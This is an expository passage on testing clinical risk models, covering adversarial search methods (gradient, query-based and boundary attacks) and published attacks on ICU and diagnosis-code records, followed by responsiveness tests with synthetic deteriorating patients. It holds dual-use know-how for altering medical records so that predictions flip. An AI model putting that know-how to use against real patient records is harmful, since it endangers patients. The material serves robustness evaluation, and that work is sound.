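A tester can fix the limit *C* and check whether any change within it flips the prediction, or look for the smallest change that does. Finding the smallest change is harder, but it shows how much each patient's data would have to change to reverse the decision. For either task, the choice of search method depends mostly on how much of the model the tester can see.

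### Following the model's slope

With white-box access, the tester can calculate how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes. The calculation uses a loss *L*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For a patient who survived, a common choice is *L* = −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted risk of death. The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) lists the slope of this loss for each feature.

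The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for images in 2014, takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*)).

Each feature moves by the full budget ε, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. For the invented patient at 18%, the slopes are 0.18 times the weights, which gives 0.09 for systolic pressure, 0.072 for creatinine and 0.054 for glucose. Age also has a slope, but the tester holds it fixed. All three slopes are positive, so the features rise together, and the prediction flips at ε = 0.11, which matches the rule for linear models. One step is enough here because a linear score has the same slopes everywhere.

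In a curved model, relying on the slope at the starting point can cause the method to miss a flip. Suppose that raising one measurement by *z* standard deviations adds 0.8*z* − *z*² to the log-odds, that nothing else may change, and that the patient again needs 0.13 to cross the threshold. With a budget of 0.8, the method raises the measurement by the full 0.8 in one step. The two terms cancel at that point, so the prediction is unchanged and the test records no flip, even though any rise between about 0.23 and 0.57 would have produced one.

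Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking many small steps and recalculating the slope after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))).

α is the step length, and Π moves any feature outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With α = 0.1, the measurement in the example moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The log-odds rise to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.15 above their starting value, and the prediction flips at the third step. Testers usually repeat the search from several random starting points, because a single search can end at a local maximum below the threshold. Π can also keep each value within its range, but relations between features need the penalties or repairs described earlier.

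Both methods fail where the gradient is zero. This is the case almost everywhere for a tree model, because its output is flat between steps. A neural network can have the same problem if the software rounds or replaces values before the network receives them, or if the predicted probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The search then makes no progress, even though a small change might flip the prediction.

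### Searching with only the model's answers

A hospital that rents a model may receive only its probabilities. It can still estimate the slope for one feature by raising that feature slightly, lowering it by the same amount, and dividing the difference in predictions by the difference in values. This takes two queries per feature, so each step of the search takes 7,296 queries for an intensive-care record of 3,648 numbers.

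If the hospital sees only whether the model flags the patient, this estimate is useless, because a small change nearly always leaves the answer the same. A boundary search starts from the other side of the threshold instead:

1. Choose a record that gets the opposite decision, such as another patient's.
2. Query the record halfway between it and the original. Keep the half of the line on which the decision changes, and repeat until the boundary lies within a very short interval.
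3. From the point on the boundary, send *B* copies with small random displacements *u*₁ to *u*_B. Set *s* = +1 for each copy with the flipped decision and *s* = −1 for the others. The average *g* = (*s*₁*u*₁ + … + *s*_B*u*_B)/*B* points roughly straight across the boundary.
4. Take a step in the direction *g*, then return to the boundary by halving the line to the original record. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance stops shrinking.

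HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) works this way. It does not require the model's gradients, so it can also test tree models.

For the invented patient, suppose the search starts from a flagged patient with the same values except for a glucose 2 standard deviations higher. Ten queries place the boundary at a glucose rise of 0.43 standard deviations, to within 0.002. The nearest point on the boundary is only 0.18 away in ℓ₂ distance, and reaching it takes rises of 0.13 in pressure, 0.10 in creatinine and 0.08 in glucose. A tester who stopped after step 2 would therefore report more than twice the patient's true distance from a flip.

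| Search | What it needs | When it misses flips |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | The decision | There are many features |
| Fast gradient sign method | The model's slopes | The slope changes direction within the budget |
| Projected gradient descent | The model's slopes | The slopes are zero or hidden, or every path ends on a low peak |
| Estimated slopes | Probabilities, two queries per feature | The output moves in steps |
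| Boundary search | The decision, and a record on the other side | The search stops early, or halfway records make no sense (half a diagnosis) |

Finding one permitted change that flips a patient's prediction is enough to show that the prediction can flip, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The share of patients for whom a search finds such a change is therefore a lower bound on the share whose predictions could flip.

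Random trials give the clearest example of how low the bound can be. In the earlier linear model with 3,648 inputs and weights of 0.001, moving every input by 0.04 standard deviations in the harmful direction was enough to flip the prediction for the patient at 18% risk. If each input instead moves up or down by that amount at random, most of the movements cancel, and their total effect varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001 × 0.04 × √3,648, or about 0.0024. A flip would need an effect 54 times that large. A tester could therefore run a million random trials on this model, see no flips and conclude that it is stable, even though one gradient step would reverse the decision.

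### An intensive-care network attacked hour by hour

Sun and colleagues adapted a gradient search to the intensive-care mortality network described earlier. Their aim was to single out a few susceptible entries, so a search that moved all 912 by a little was no use to them. They also worried about what dense changes do to a medical record: adding hypertension and heart failure to a patient who had neither creates a new illness. Their search looks for an altered record *X′* that minimises

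max(*Z*_old(*X′*) − *Z*_new(*X′*), −κ) + λ · Σ|*X′*ᵢⱼ − *X*ᵢⱼ|.

*Z*_old is the network's raw score, before conversion to a probability, for the outcome it now predicts, and *Z*_new is its raw score for the opposite outcome. The first term falls as the prediction approaches a flip. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the search should go. It is often set to 0, so the term stops falling once the prediction flips. The second term is the ℓ₁ distance between the original and altered records, multiplied by a penalty λ.

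The ℓ₁ distance leaves most entries unchanged because it penalizes even tiny changes at the full rate of λ per unit. A squared distance would barely penalize tiny changes, so the search would make hundreds of them. After each gradient step, the program replaces every change *d* with sign(*d*) · max(|*d*| − λ, 0). If λ is 0.01, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and a change of 0.006 becomes 0.

Sun and colleagues ran the search with a range of penalties and picked the best result for each patient by a score, √(*M*² + 2*P*²), where *M* is the largest single change and *P* is the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight on *P* because they cared more about changing few entries, but the doubling made little difference at the values they report. With *M* = 0.15 and *P* = 0.03, the first term is 0.0225 and the second is 0.0018, so the score still depends almost entirely on *M*.

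The dataset contained 37,559 records, 11.1% of which ended in death. For training, the researchers discarded survivors until the two outcomes were equally common. A network trained this way overestimates the risk of death, and if it is otherwise well calibrated, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 11%. On the test data, the network identified 81% of the deaths, but only 41% of the patients it flagged died. The decision boundary was therefore close to many survivors, which may partly explain why predictions of survival were easier to reverse. In more than half of these patients, an average change below 0.02 was enough to reverse the prediction. A higher threshold would have moved the boundary away from the survivors and towards the patients who died.

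To rank the measurements, Sun and colleagues multiplied the largest change the attack made to each grid entry in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that entry. They then summed each measurement's results over the 48 hours.

| Rank | Survival to death | Score | Death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide pressure | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
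| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH and albumin | 0.54 |

Body temperature scored 0.05 in one direction and 0.04 in the other. A measurement that must move further to cause a flip gets a higher score. Creatinine may have scored 1.95 when the network predicts death just because those predictions took larger changes to reverse, so the score does not mean that creatinine errors are four times as dangerous in that direction. The score also depends on the single largest change in the whole group, which could come from one unusual patient.

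Carbon dioxide, albumin and glucose in the final hour were the entries most susceptible to changes that flipped a prediction from survival to death. Respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium mattered more in earlier hours. Susceptible entries were generally concentrated in the late hours, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how the network retains and discards information. The data preparation could also explain this. The median record had 32 hours of data, and the researchers padded shorter records at the start to reach 48 hours, so the first 16 hours of at least half the records contained no real data to alter.

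Would a clinician accept the altered records? Sun and colleagues enforced no strict constraints and report no review by clinicians, and there is reason for doubt. Acidity, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide in the blood are tied together by a chemical equation:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure)).

With a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If the pressure rises to 50 mmHg and the bicarbonate stays the same, the pH must fall to 7.30. In flips from survival to death, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate had two of the three highest scores, while pH ranked twelfth with 0.14. Many of the altered blood gases therefore had inconsistent values, unless carbon dioxide and bicarbonate changed in proportion. An intensive-care doctor could notice this, although hourly averages and filled-in values can also break the relationship in unaltered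 records.

The attack also doesn't resemble a real laboratory error. Laboratories don't measure creatinine every hour, and Sun and colleagues filled each gap with an average of the patient's own values. One wrong result would shift all the filled hours a little, whereas the attack can change the value for a single hour without changing the hours around it.

Another step in preparing the data makes the changes smaller than they look. Before scaling the data, the researchers replaced values far outside the middle half of each measurement's distribution. If the middle half of the sodium values ran from 136 to 142 mmol/L (invented figures), this step would replace everything below 127 or above 151, and a change of 0.15 would be 3.6 mmol/L, which is a believable error. But it would also replace true readings from some of the sickest patients, so the test provides little information about how the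 network handles those readings.

In one sample patient, the attack pushed the prediction towards death by lowering creatinine, and in another it pushed the prediction towards survival by raising it. This raises more doubt about the network than about the records, because high creatinine usually means failing kidneys. Low values can reflect muscle wasting, so the pattern isn't necessarily wrong, but a hospital would want to know about it before using the model. Sun and colleagues suggest that the susceptibility scores could help clinicians decide how often to repeat expensive laboratory tests. They did not try this, and the scores describe one network, so another model of the same patients could give a different ranking.

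Later work kept this approach and tried to make the altered records more realistic. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* uses the time structure of the record to guide the attack. Wang and colleagues added a term to an objective similar to the one above, to try to make altered records follow the same distribution as real ones. The term is the density of a Gaussian centred on the altered record, evaluated at the original. With the identity matrix as its covariance, this density depends only on the ℓ₂ distance between the two records. It favours altered records close to the patient's own values but contains no information about other patients, so a record with a self-contradictory blood gas could still score well.

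### Why diagnosis codes need a different search

Many risk models take as input a history of visits, each with a set of diagnosis codes. A code is either present (1) or absent (0). A gradient step that moved the heart attack code from 0 to 0.04 would produce an invalid record, and rounding to the nearest valid record would undo the change.

The slope can still help choose which code to change, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose a logistic model gives a patient a risk of 5%, and adding a certain code would raise the log-odds by 3. The slope at the starting point is 0.05 × 0.95 × 3, or about 0.14, which suggests a new risk of 19%, just below a 20% threshold. The true new risk is 51%. A search based on the slope would therefore miss this code, even though adding it raises the risk far above the threshold.

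The remaining option is to change whole codes by removing, adding or replacing them. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changes. If a record has 85 codes, each with ten possible replacements, there are about three trillion ways to replace five of them. Every attack on codes therefore uses shortcuts to choose which codes to change and what to replace them with.

An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) were the first to attack such histories, in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. Their method, LAVA, targets networks with an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each part of the history. It combines these weights with a saliency map, a list of how strongly each feature affects the output, and is designed to change as few features as possible. Wang and colleagues point out that it works only on features coded as present or absent. The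 attack reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This area summarises how well a model finds patients with the outcome without raising false alarms. Random guessing gives an area of about the share of patients who have the outcome, so 0.08 is worse than guessing only if more than about 8% of patients have it.

Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, ran LAVA against RETAIN, a recurrent network that gives more weight to recent visits. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 43% for mortality in the Boston intensive-care data and from 73% to 44% for hypertension in a Chinese dataset. If no wrong prediction became right, LAVA reversed 47% and 40% of the correct ones. (Watson and Al Moubayed also quote the original result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%, but An and colleagues report it for the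 precision-recall area, which is a different measure.)

An and colleagues say that the method minimises the likelihood of detection. Watson and Al Moubayed say that it uses the saliency score to avoid changes that an expert would easily notice. However, a saliency score measures which inputs affect the model's output, and these may not match what a doctor would notice. Confirming the claim would require people to read the altered histories.

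### Choosing the visit, the code and the substitute

Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, assumed that the attacker could send records to the model and read its scores, but knew nothing of its parameters. Their method first gives each visit a contribution score, the change in predicted risk when the history grows by that visit:

ξₜ = *F*(visits 1 to *t*) − *F*(visits 1 to *t* − 1).

The program scores each code within a visit by removing it and measuring how far the prediction falls, then uses the scores as starting probabilities. It draws a visit and then a code, tries up to ten substitutes from the same diagnostic category, and keeps the one that moves the prediction furthest in the wanted direction. The size of that change serves as a reward, which makes useful positions more likely to be chosen in later attempts. Because positions are drawn at random, the search can recover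 from a poor first choice, unlike a method that always takes the highest score.

Their worked patient had 23 codes over six visits, and HiTANet, a network that uses the timing of visits, gave a heart-failure score of 0.70. MedAttacker replaced three codes:

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, a disorder of the neck |
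| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, a form of chronic bronchitis |

The score fell to 0.33 and the prediction changed from heart failure to no heart failure. The odds fell by a factor of almost five. This is better evidence of a fault than most of the flips on the diabetes records, because it is hard to see why pain moving from the lower back to the neck should make heart failure less likely. The other two swaps also stay close to the original diagnoses. Ye and colleagues argue that substitutes from the same category keep the record reasonable to a human reader, but they report no test of this. A reader might notice that the patient's alcohol dependence is in remission at the second visit and that alcohol abuse appears again at the third and fourth, although coders disagree and real histories contain similar sequences.

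The experiments used insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with test sets of 1,431 to 1,848 patients. An average heart-failure record had about 39 visits and 164 codes. The attacker had access to 20 visits and could change five codes. The targets were RETAIN, HiTANet and SAnD, a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Most of the competing search methods came from research on text and treated a visit as a sentence and a code as a word. The table gives the share of test patients whose correct prediction flipped, averaged over the three networks.

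| Search | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| TextBugger | 6.1% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| PWWS | 10.5% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| MedAttacker | 11.8% | 14.6% | 15.3% |

The models, the patients and the limit of five changes were the same in every row. A hospital that relied on random trials would have estimated that about 1% of patients were vulnerable, roughly a twelfth of the share a better search found. For the transformer on heart failure, TextBugger flipped the predictions for 4 of the 1,848 patients, fewer than the 7 flipped by random changes, while MedAttacker flipped 64. The true figures are probably higher still. With HiTANet on heart failure, MedAttacker's rate rose from 23% to 31% when it could change 15 codes instead of five, and to about the same level when it could reach 40 visits instead of 20. The rates are also calculated over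 all test patients, including those the model had already misclassified.

MedAttacker's lead over PWWS, a method that always takes the highest-scoring word, is small, and PWWS flipped more predictions in three of the nine pairings of network and disease. More access to the network did not always help either. Against RETAIN, LAVA could use the network's slopes and flipped more patients' predictions than MedAttacker for heart failure (12.3% against 9.0%) and kidney disease (10.9% against 8.8%), but fewer for dementia (11.4% against 14.7%). Ye and colleagues suggest that the smaller dementia dataset made the slopes inaccurate. The poor fit between slopes and whole codes could also explain the result. A tester with full access should therefore also run searches that ignore the slopes, and count a patient as vulnerable if any search succeeds.

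Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as steadier because MedAttacker flipped SAnD's predictions for fewer than 5% of patients in the heart failure and dementia tests. In their kidney disease test, however, it flipped more predictions with SAnD (12.9%) than with RETAIN (8.8%). Given these results, nobody should choose a model type for its steadiness without testing it on the disease in question.

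### Using a medical ontology to find similar codes

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam et al., 2024) attacks survival models, which predict the time until an event, here acute kidney injury. These models rank patients by urgency and may have no threshold for a prediction to cross, so an attack succeeds when it reverses the order of two patients.

SurvAttack can remove, add or replace codes. It finds similar codes using a medical ontology, a tree in which broad groups branch into specific conditions or drugs. Codes under the same branch are called siblings. Diagnosis codes come from ICD-9 and drug codes from ATC, which groups drugs by use and chemistry. Some siblings are mutually exclusive, such as open and closed fractures of the same bone, so SurvAttack keeps only siblings that appear with the original code often enough in the data, with a cutoff of 0.75.

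That filter makes sense for additions, since a patient with both type 1 and type 2 diabetes would look odd. For replacements it seems backwards, because it favours codes that patients tend to have at the same time and excludes swaps such as replacing type 2 with type 1. The record after that swap is coherent because it contains only one of the two codes, and a coder could easily make that mistake.

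The search first scores every possible removal and addition by

*h* = Δ*F* · exp(λ · *SI*),

where Δ*F* is the change in the predicted time and *SI* is the similarity between the old and new histories. A separate neural network turns each history into a list of numbers, and *SI* is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so identical histories score 1. The program then works down the ranking. It keeps each change that moves the prediction the right way and tries a replacement wherever it considers a removal. It stops when it reaches its target or when the similarity would fall below 0.90. No limit applies to the number of codes.

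The data covered 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of five visits and 66 codes each. SurvAttack altered the records of 3,549 of these patients to attack four survival networks. The researchers measured performance by the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The four models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 before the attack and between 0.06 and 0.08 afterwards, ranking almost every pair in the wrong order. Random changes lowered the score of one model, CoxCC, from 0.71 to only 0.64, while SurvAttack lowered it to 0.08.

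Achieving such low scores requires the recorded outcomes as well as access to predictions. The attack alters every patient's data and uses the outcomes to decide which way to shift each prediction. It shortens the predicted time for patients with no recorded kidney injury and lengthens it for those who had one, which reverses the ranking of the two groups. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues reply that an attacker may know from medical judgment which patients are urgent. The effect was much smaller among patients who had an injury, partly because CoxCC had ranked them little better than chance to begin with. Its score for these patients fell from 0.55 to 0.46.

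In a worked example, SurvAttack altered a patient record of 44 codes by removing two, replacing four and adding five. One replacement swapped a sedative for another from the same group. The predicted time to kidney injury fell from 6.03 to 4.32 (the true value was 6.86), which would make the patient look more urgent. Although a quarter of the record had changed, its similarity to the original was 0.96, well above the minimum allowed. The network that measures similarity was trained to predict survival, so it may overlook differences that matter to someone reading the record but not to survival prediction.

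Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe their changes as clinically meaningful but report no clinician's opinion of them. The diagnosis SurvAttack added most often, in 12.4% of its adversarial attacks, was a heart attack, which no doctor would overlook. The researchers cite evidence that a heart attack multiplies the risk of acute kidney injury by 2.6, so it is correct for a model to predict an earlier injury after this addition. The patient's risk can change even though the ontology keeps each new code near some code already in the record.

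| | LAVA | MedAttacker | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Model's internal values | Predicted scores | Predicted times, plus recorded outcomes |
| Choice of positions | Saliency map and attention weights | Visit first, then code, with learned probabilities | Ranking by effect and similarity |
| Permitted change | Features coded as present or absent | Replacement within a diagnostic category | Removal, addition or replacement, using siblings in an ontology |
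| Data | Longitudinal health records; rerun on Boston and Chinese data | Insurance claims for three diseases | One university medical centre |
| Codes changed | As few as possible | Up to 5, or 15 in one experiment | No fixed number; 11 of 44 in the worked case |
| Result | Precision-recall area from 0.5 to 0.08 | 12–15% of test patients flipped on average | Concordance from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08 |

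The results in the last row cannot be ranked against each other because the measures, the patients and the permitted changes all differ. The only direct comparison is between LAVA and MedAttacker on RETAIN.

### Newer models and the same searches

These attacks date from 2018 to 2024. The survey by Chang and colleagues lists only two such attacks on disease risk prediction, including MedAttacker. The more recent attacks on tabular data by Simonetto and colleagues and by Ben-Tov and colleagues still use the model's gradient.

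The models under attack have changed more than the search methods. Sun and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues all attacked networks trained for a single prediction task. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is instead trained on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial, before it receives any patient data. To make a prediction, it takes the records and outcomes of known patients together with the new profile, and it needs no further training. Its output generally still has a gradient with respect to the new profile, so projected gradient descent can apply, and a boundary search needs only the model's predictions.

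The prediction also depends on which known patients the hospital supplies as its reference set. A prediction that no permitted change can flip with one reference set may flip easily with another, even though the model's parameters are identical. A hospital that updates its reference set every month would therefore have to repeat the search after each update, and could not rely on a vendor's test that used other patients.

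## Testing whether predicted risk rises when a patient is made sicker

A tester can start from a healthy patient's record, push its values into dangerous ranges, and check whether the predicted risk rises. A mortality model that predicts a 2% risk at sixteen breaths a minute and still predicts 2% at four lacks responsiveness. Adversarial attacks would not reveal this failure, because they search for small changes in the record that move the prediction too far.

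Pias and colleagues ran this reverse test on a large scale. They warn that clinical models could become even less responsive if developers optimise for a common measure of robustness, which gives better scores to models whose predictions change little when the input changes.

### Building sick patients from healthy ones

Each generated mortality case began with a seed, the record of a real intensive-care patient who survived. Pias and colleagues chose seeds from MIMIC-III whose average values over 48 hours were in the ideal range and whose readings varied no more than was typical for the dataset. All the mortality cases came from only eight of these patients.

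To vary one vital sign, the researchers went through its observed range in steps of one unit. At each step, they replaced the seed's readings with 48 random values around that level, one per hour. The other measurements kept their healthy values, so a case of severe fever might be an otherwise healthy patient with a temperature of about 41 °C for two days. In other cases, they changed two signs together, or six: both blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature.

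| Kind of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Several vital signs changed | 126,950 |
| Two vital signs changed | 42,500 |
| One vital sign changed | 7,075 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale scores changed | 970 |
| Gradual deterioration | 12 |
| Total | 177,507 |

The researchers created the cases of gradual deterioration with gradient ascent, which uses the model's gradient as many attacks do. They started from a survivor's record and changed it step by step in the direction that most increased the LSTM's predicted risk of death. In nine cases, one vital sign worsened over the 48 hours: systolic pressure fell, breathing rate rose or temperature fell. In the other three, oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic pressure worsened together.

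Pias and colleagues also labelled every case with a correct answer. If vital signs stayed in a critical range, the label was death, so a model passed only if its predicted risk exceeded its threshold, which was 0.22 for the mortality curves. Two doctors, both co-authors, estimated the risk for the 12 deteriorating cases and six others. The researchers inferred the remaining 177,489 labels from published ranges for healthy people.

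### How the mortality models responded

Three models trained on MIMIC-III underwent the full set of tests. Logistic regression used 714 summary statistics for each record, such as the mean and maximum of each measurement. The plain LSTM used the hourly values directly, and the channel-wise LSTM processed each measurement separately before combining them. The table shows how many of the dangerous cases each model flagged.

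| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Logistic regression did as well as the LSTM when one sign was abnormal, but it flagged almost no patients when several were abnormal. Thirteen of the 17 measurements had negative weights, and the weight for temperature was strongly negative. When all six signs were critically high, the model predicted a lower risk than it did for the healthy seed in every case.

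The channel-wise LSTM had the opposite pattern. Its average predicted risk was 0.05 for very fast breathing and no more than 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C. Its predicted risk rose in more than 90% of the six-sign cases, so small responses like these apparently add up. The plain LSTM's predicted risk rose at both ends of the systolic range but hardly moved for low oxygen saturation, slow breathing or abnormal glucose. Most units in one of its internal layers also reacted little or not at all to glucose, so the problem was not just a threshold set slightly too high.

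The LSTM's lead on gradual deterioration is weak evidence that it is the better model. The search followed the LSTM's gradient, so it made the changes that the LSTM reacts to most. The average risks reported for the cases the LSTM caught were 0.22 or 0.23, barely at the threshold.

In the pair of coma-scale cases mentioned earlier, the channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.58 to a patient with a total of 12 and 0.01 to a patient with a total of 10, though both totals count as moderate injuries. It also gave risks near zero in 15 cases of severe injury. The plain LSTM gave a patient with a total of 7 a much higher chance of survival than one with a total of 9. Logistic regression gave every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3, and Pias and colleagues suggest that simpler models may suit scores of this kind.

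The study's best-known figure, that the models missed 66% of injuries, appears in the abstract, but the results section does not show how it was calculated. The average miss rate for the three models was 67% with one critical sign and 60% with several, so 66% fairly reflects the general level. However, readers cannot tell which cases it covers.

Changing the type of model helped somewhat. A transformer responded more than the LSTM did to fast breathing, low temperature and high systolic pressure, but it missed slow breathing and fever. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most signs except fast breathing. Two other tree methods, XGBoost and AdaBoost, hardly reacted. The researchers also trained models on eICU, a collection of 30,681 intensive-care records from many hospitals, and tested them on the same generated patients. The transformer's predictions fluctuated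 widely.

Giving deaths more influence in training made little difference. Pias and colleagues tried weighting each death more heavily, and they tried adding artificial deaths with SMOTE and AdaSyn, which interpolate between real ones. Some responses improved and others got worse. One would expect this, because interpolation cannot produce a body temperature more extreme than any among the real deaths.

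### Cancer models and mistaken labels

The researchers repeated the test on models that predict five-year cancer survival, using records of 248,751 breast cancer patients and 205,555 lung cancer patients from SEER, a US cancer registry. These models raise an alarm when the predicted probability of survival falls below a threshold, which is 0.71 for the breast cancer network.

That network raised no alarm for a tumour of any size. When the researchers increased the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, it raised alarms for 74.4% of cases in the most extensive category and none in the two milder ones. It did much better when the tumour, lymph nodes and grade (how abnormal the cells look) were all at their worst, raising alarms for 90% of records taken from survivors. The lung cancer network raised alarms for 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph-node cases. These rates are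 less impressive than they look because 84% of the lung cancer patients in the data died, and a model trained on such data will readily predict death.

The tumour sizes ranged from 0 to 986 mm because those were the limits in the data. Judging by the number of cases in each size category, the sizes were spread almost evenly over this range, so about 70% of the generated breast cancer patients in this test had a tumour more than 30 cm across. A model's failure to respond to such a tumour is weak evidence of how it would perform on real patients.

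The grade test has a different fault, which lies in its labels. Pias and colleagues set the grade to 2, 3 or 4 in the records of 21,723 survivors, labelled all the results as deaths, and found that the network raised alarms for only 5% to 7% of them. Yet their own counts show that 66,121 of the 81,749 grade 3 patients in the registry survived, as did 2,362 of the 3,002 with grade 4. A network that raised an alarm for every grade 3 or 4 patient would therefore be wrong about four times in five. The tested network's low score is due more to how the records were labelled than to how the network performed.

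### Whether the mortality cases set a fair test

The mortality labels could have the same fault. A critical vital sign is a reason to act, but it does not always mean a 22% chance of death, which a model had to predict to pass. If the healthy seed has a predicted risk of 1%, one abnormal sign has to multiply the odds of death by 28 to bring the risk to 22%.

A well-known pneumonia model shows roughly how large such effects are. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model fitted to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, with graphs showing how much each feature contributes to the prediction. A temperature above 41.5 °C added about one point or more to the log-odds of death, and a very low diastolic pressure added up to one point. One point multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises a 1% risk of death to about 2.7%. By the standard of Pias and colleagues,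 a model that predicted such a small rise would have failed to recognise a critical condition.

Hospitals have long used scores that respond to individual abnormal signs. According to *MEWS++*, the makers of one such score, the Modified Early Warning Score, set its triggers by hand to catch as many serious events as possible, so staff receive many false alarms and respond more slowly as the alarms accumulate. A model that passed every test case with a single abnormal sign could also raise many false alarms. The cases with several critical signs are a fairer test, and logistic regression's failure on them is hard to excuse because no choice of threshold can justify a predicted risk that falls when six vital signs become critical.

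Holding everything else at healthy values also creates patients who could hardly exist. Someone who breathes four times a minute for two days without a ventilator will not keep a normal oxygen saturation. If the seed's diastolic pressure is 70 mmHg, every case with a systolic pressure below 70 is impossible. The coma-scale patient who talks normally but cannot move is possible, though rare. On the researchers' distance measure, the generated cases with several abnormal signs averaged 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set. Pias and colleagues reply that real patients could have these conditions and that hospitals cannot accept such failures. That is a good argument, but it applies only to the patients who could exist.

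A simple check would be to remove the doubtful patients and see whether the results change. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a later study of heart-risk scores, generated 1,200 patients by drawing each characteristic independently. It flagged 12 (1%) as implausible, such as patients under 40 with three or more risk factors, and recalculated the main results without them. The same check on the mortality cases would probably remove far more than 1% of them.

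Pias and colleagues trained the models themselves, following public research benchmarks, and the LSTM had only 7,569 parameters. They did not test any product that hospitals use, such as the electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, an early warning score cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Their results show what can happen when researchers train standard models on these datasets in the usual way, but news coverage applied them to hospital software. *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, a press release from the researchers' university, Virginia Tech, claims that hospitals using today's models would miss 66% of critical injuries. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that systems designed to predict hospital deaths largely fail to detect worsening health.

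### Why a dangerous condition can predict survival

Even when the case is plausible and the threshold is sensible, a model may predict a low risk for a dangerous condition because past patients who had it received vigorous treatment. The high sodium levels described earlier are an example.

The pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues are the standard example. A 1990s project used these and similar records to develop models for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. On one dataset, neural networks ranked patients far better than logistic regression did, with areas under the curve of 0.86 and 0.77. But a simpler system trained on one of the datasets produced a readable rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. The rule reflected a real pattern, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive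 care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of the general population. In a later talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

A model trained on past outcomes learns an average over the treatments that patients received:

predicted risk = Σ P(treatment | profile) × P(death | profile, treatment).

To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to compare each patient's risk of death at home with their risk in hospital. The invented figures below show how much the two risks can differ.

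| | Admitted in the past | Risk if admitted | Risk if sent home | Risk the model learns | Deaths prevented by admitting 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 5% | 30% | 6% | 25 |
| No asthma | 50% | 10% | 12% | 11% | 2 |

The model's forecast is correct for both groups as long as doctors keep treating them as before. If the hospital starts admitting only patients with a predicted risk above 8%, it will send the asthma patients home, and 30 in every 100 will die instead of about 6. Their predicted risk was low because the hospital had been treating them. A more accurate model would not prevent these deaths, because even a perfect model of the same records would make the same prediction.

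Whether the asthma rule is an error therefore depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls such a model correct for insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Direct data on how asthma patients would fare without hospital care are hard to get, because researchers cannot ethically send them home to see how many die.

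The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it. They could also have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. The later model by Caruana and colleagues supported this concern, since it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

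A responsiveness test partly addresses that worry, because even with an opaque model, a tester can add asthma to a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk falls. But the test works only for features that testers think to change.

Past treatment also affects how to interpret the generated mortality cases. When a real patient's glucose falls dangerously low, staff give sugar and the level soon recovers, so one very low reading in the data may be a weak predictor of death. For the same reason, glucose that stays very low for 48 hours should be rare in the data. The generated patient is in effect untreated, and the model has had almost no such patients to learn from. A low predicted risk could be a reasonable forecast for patients who are treated promptly and still be useless as an alarm, because the alarm is meant to prompt that treatment.

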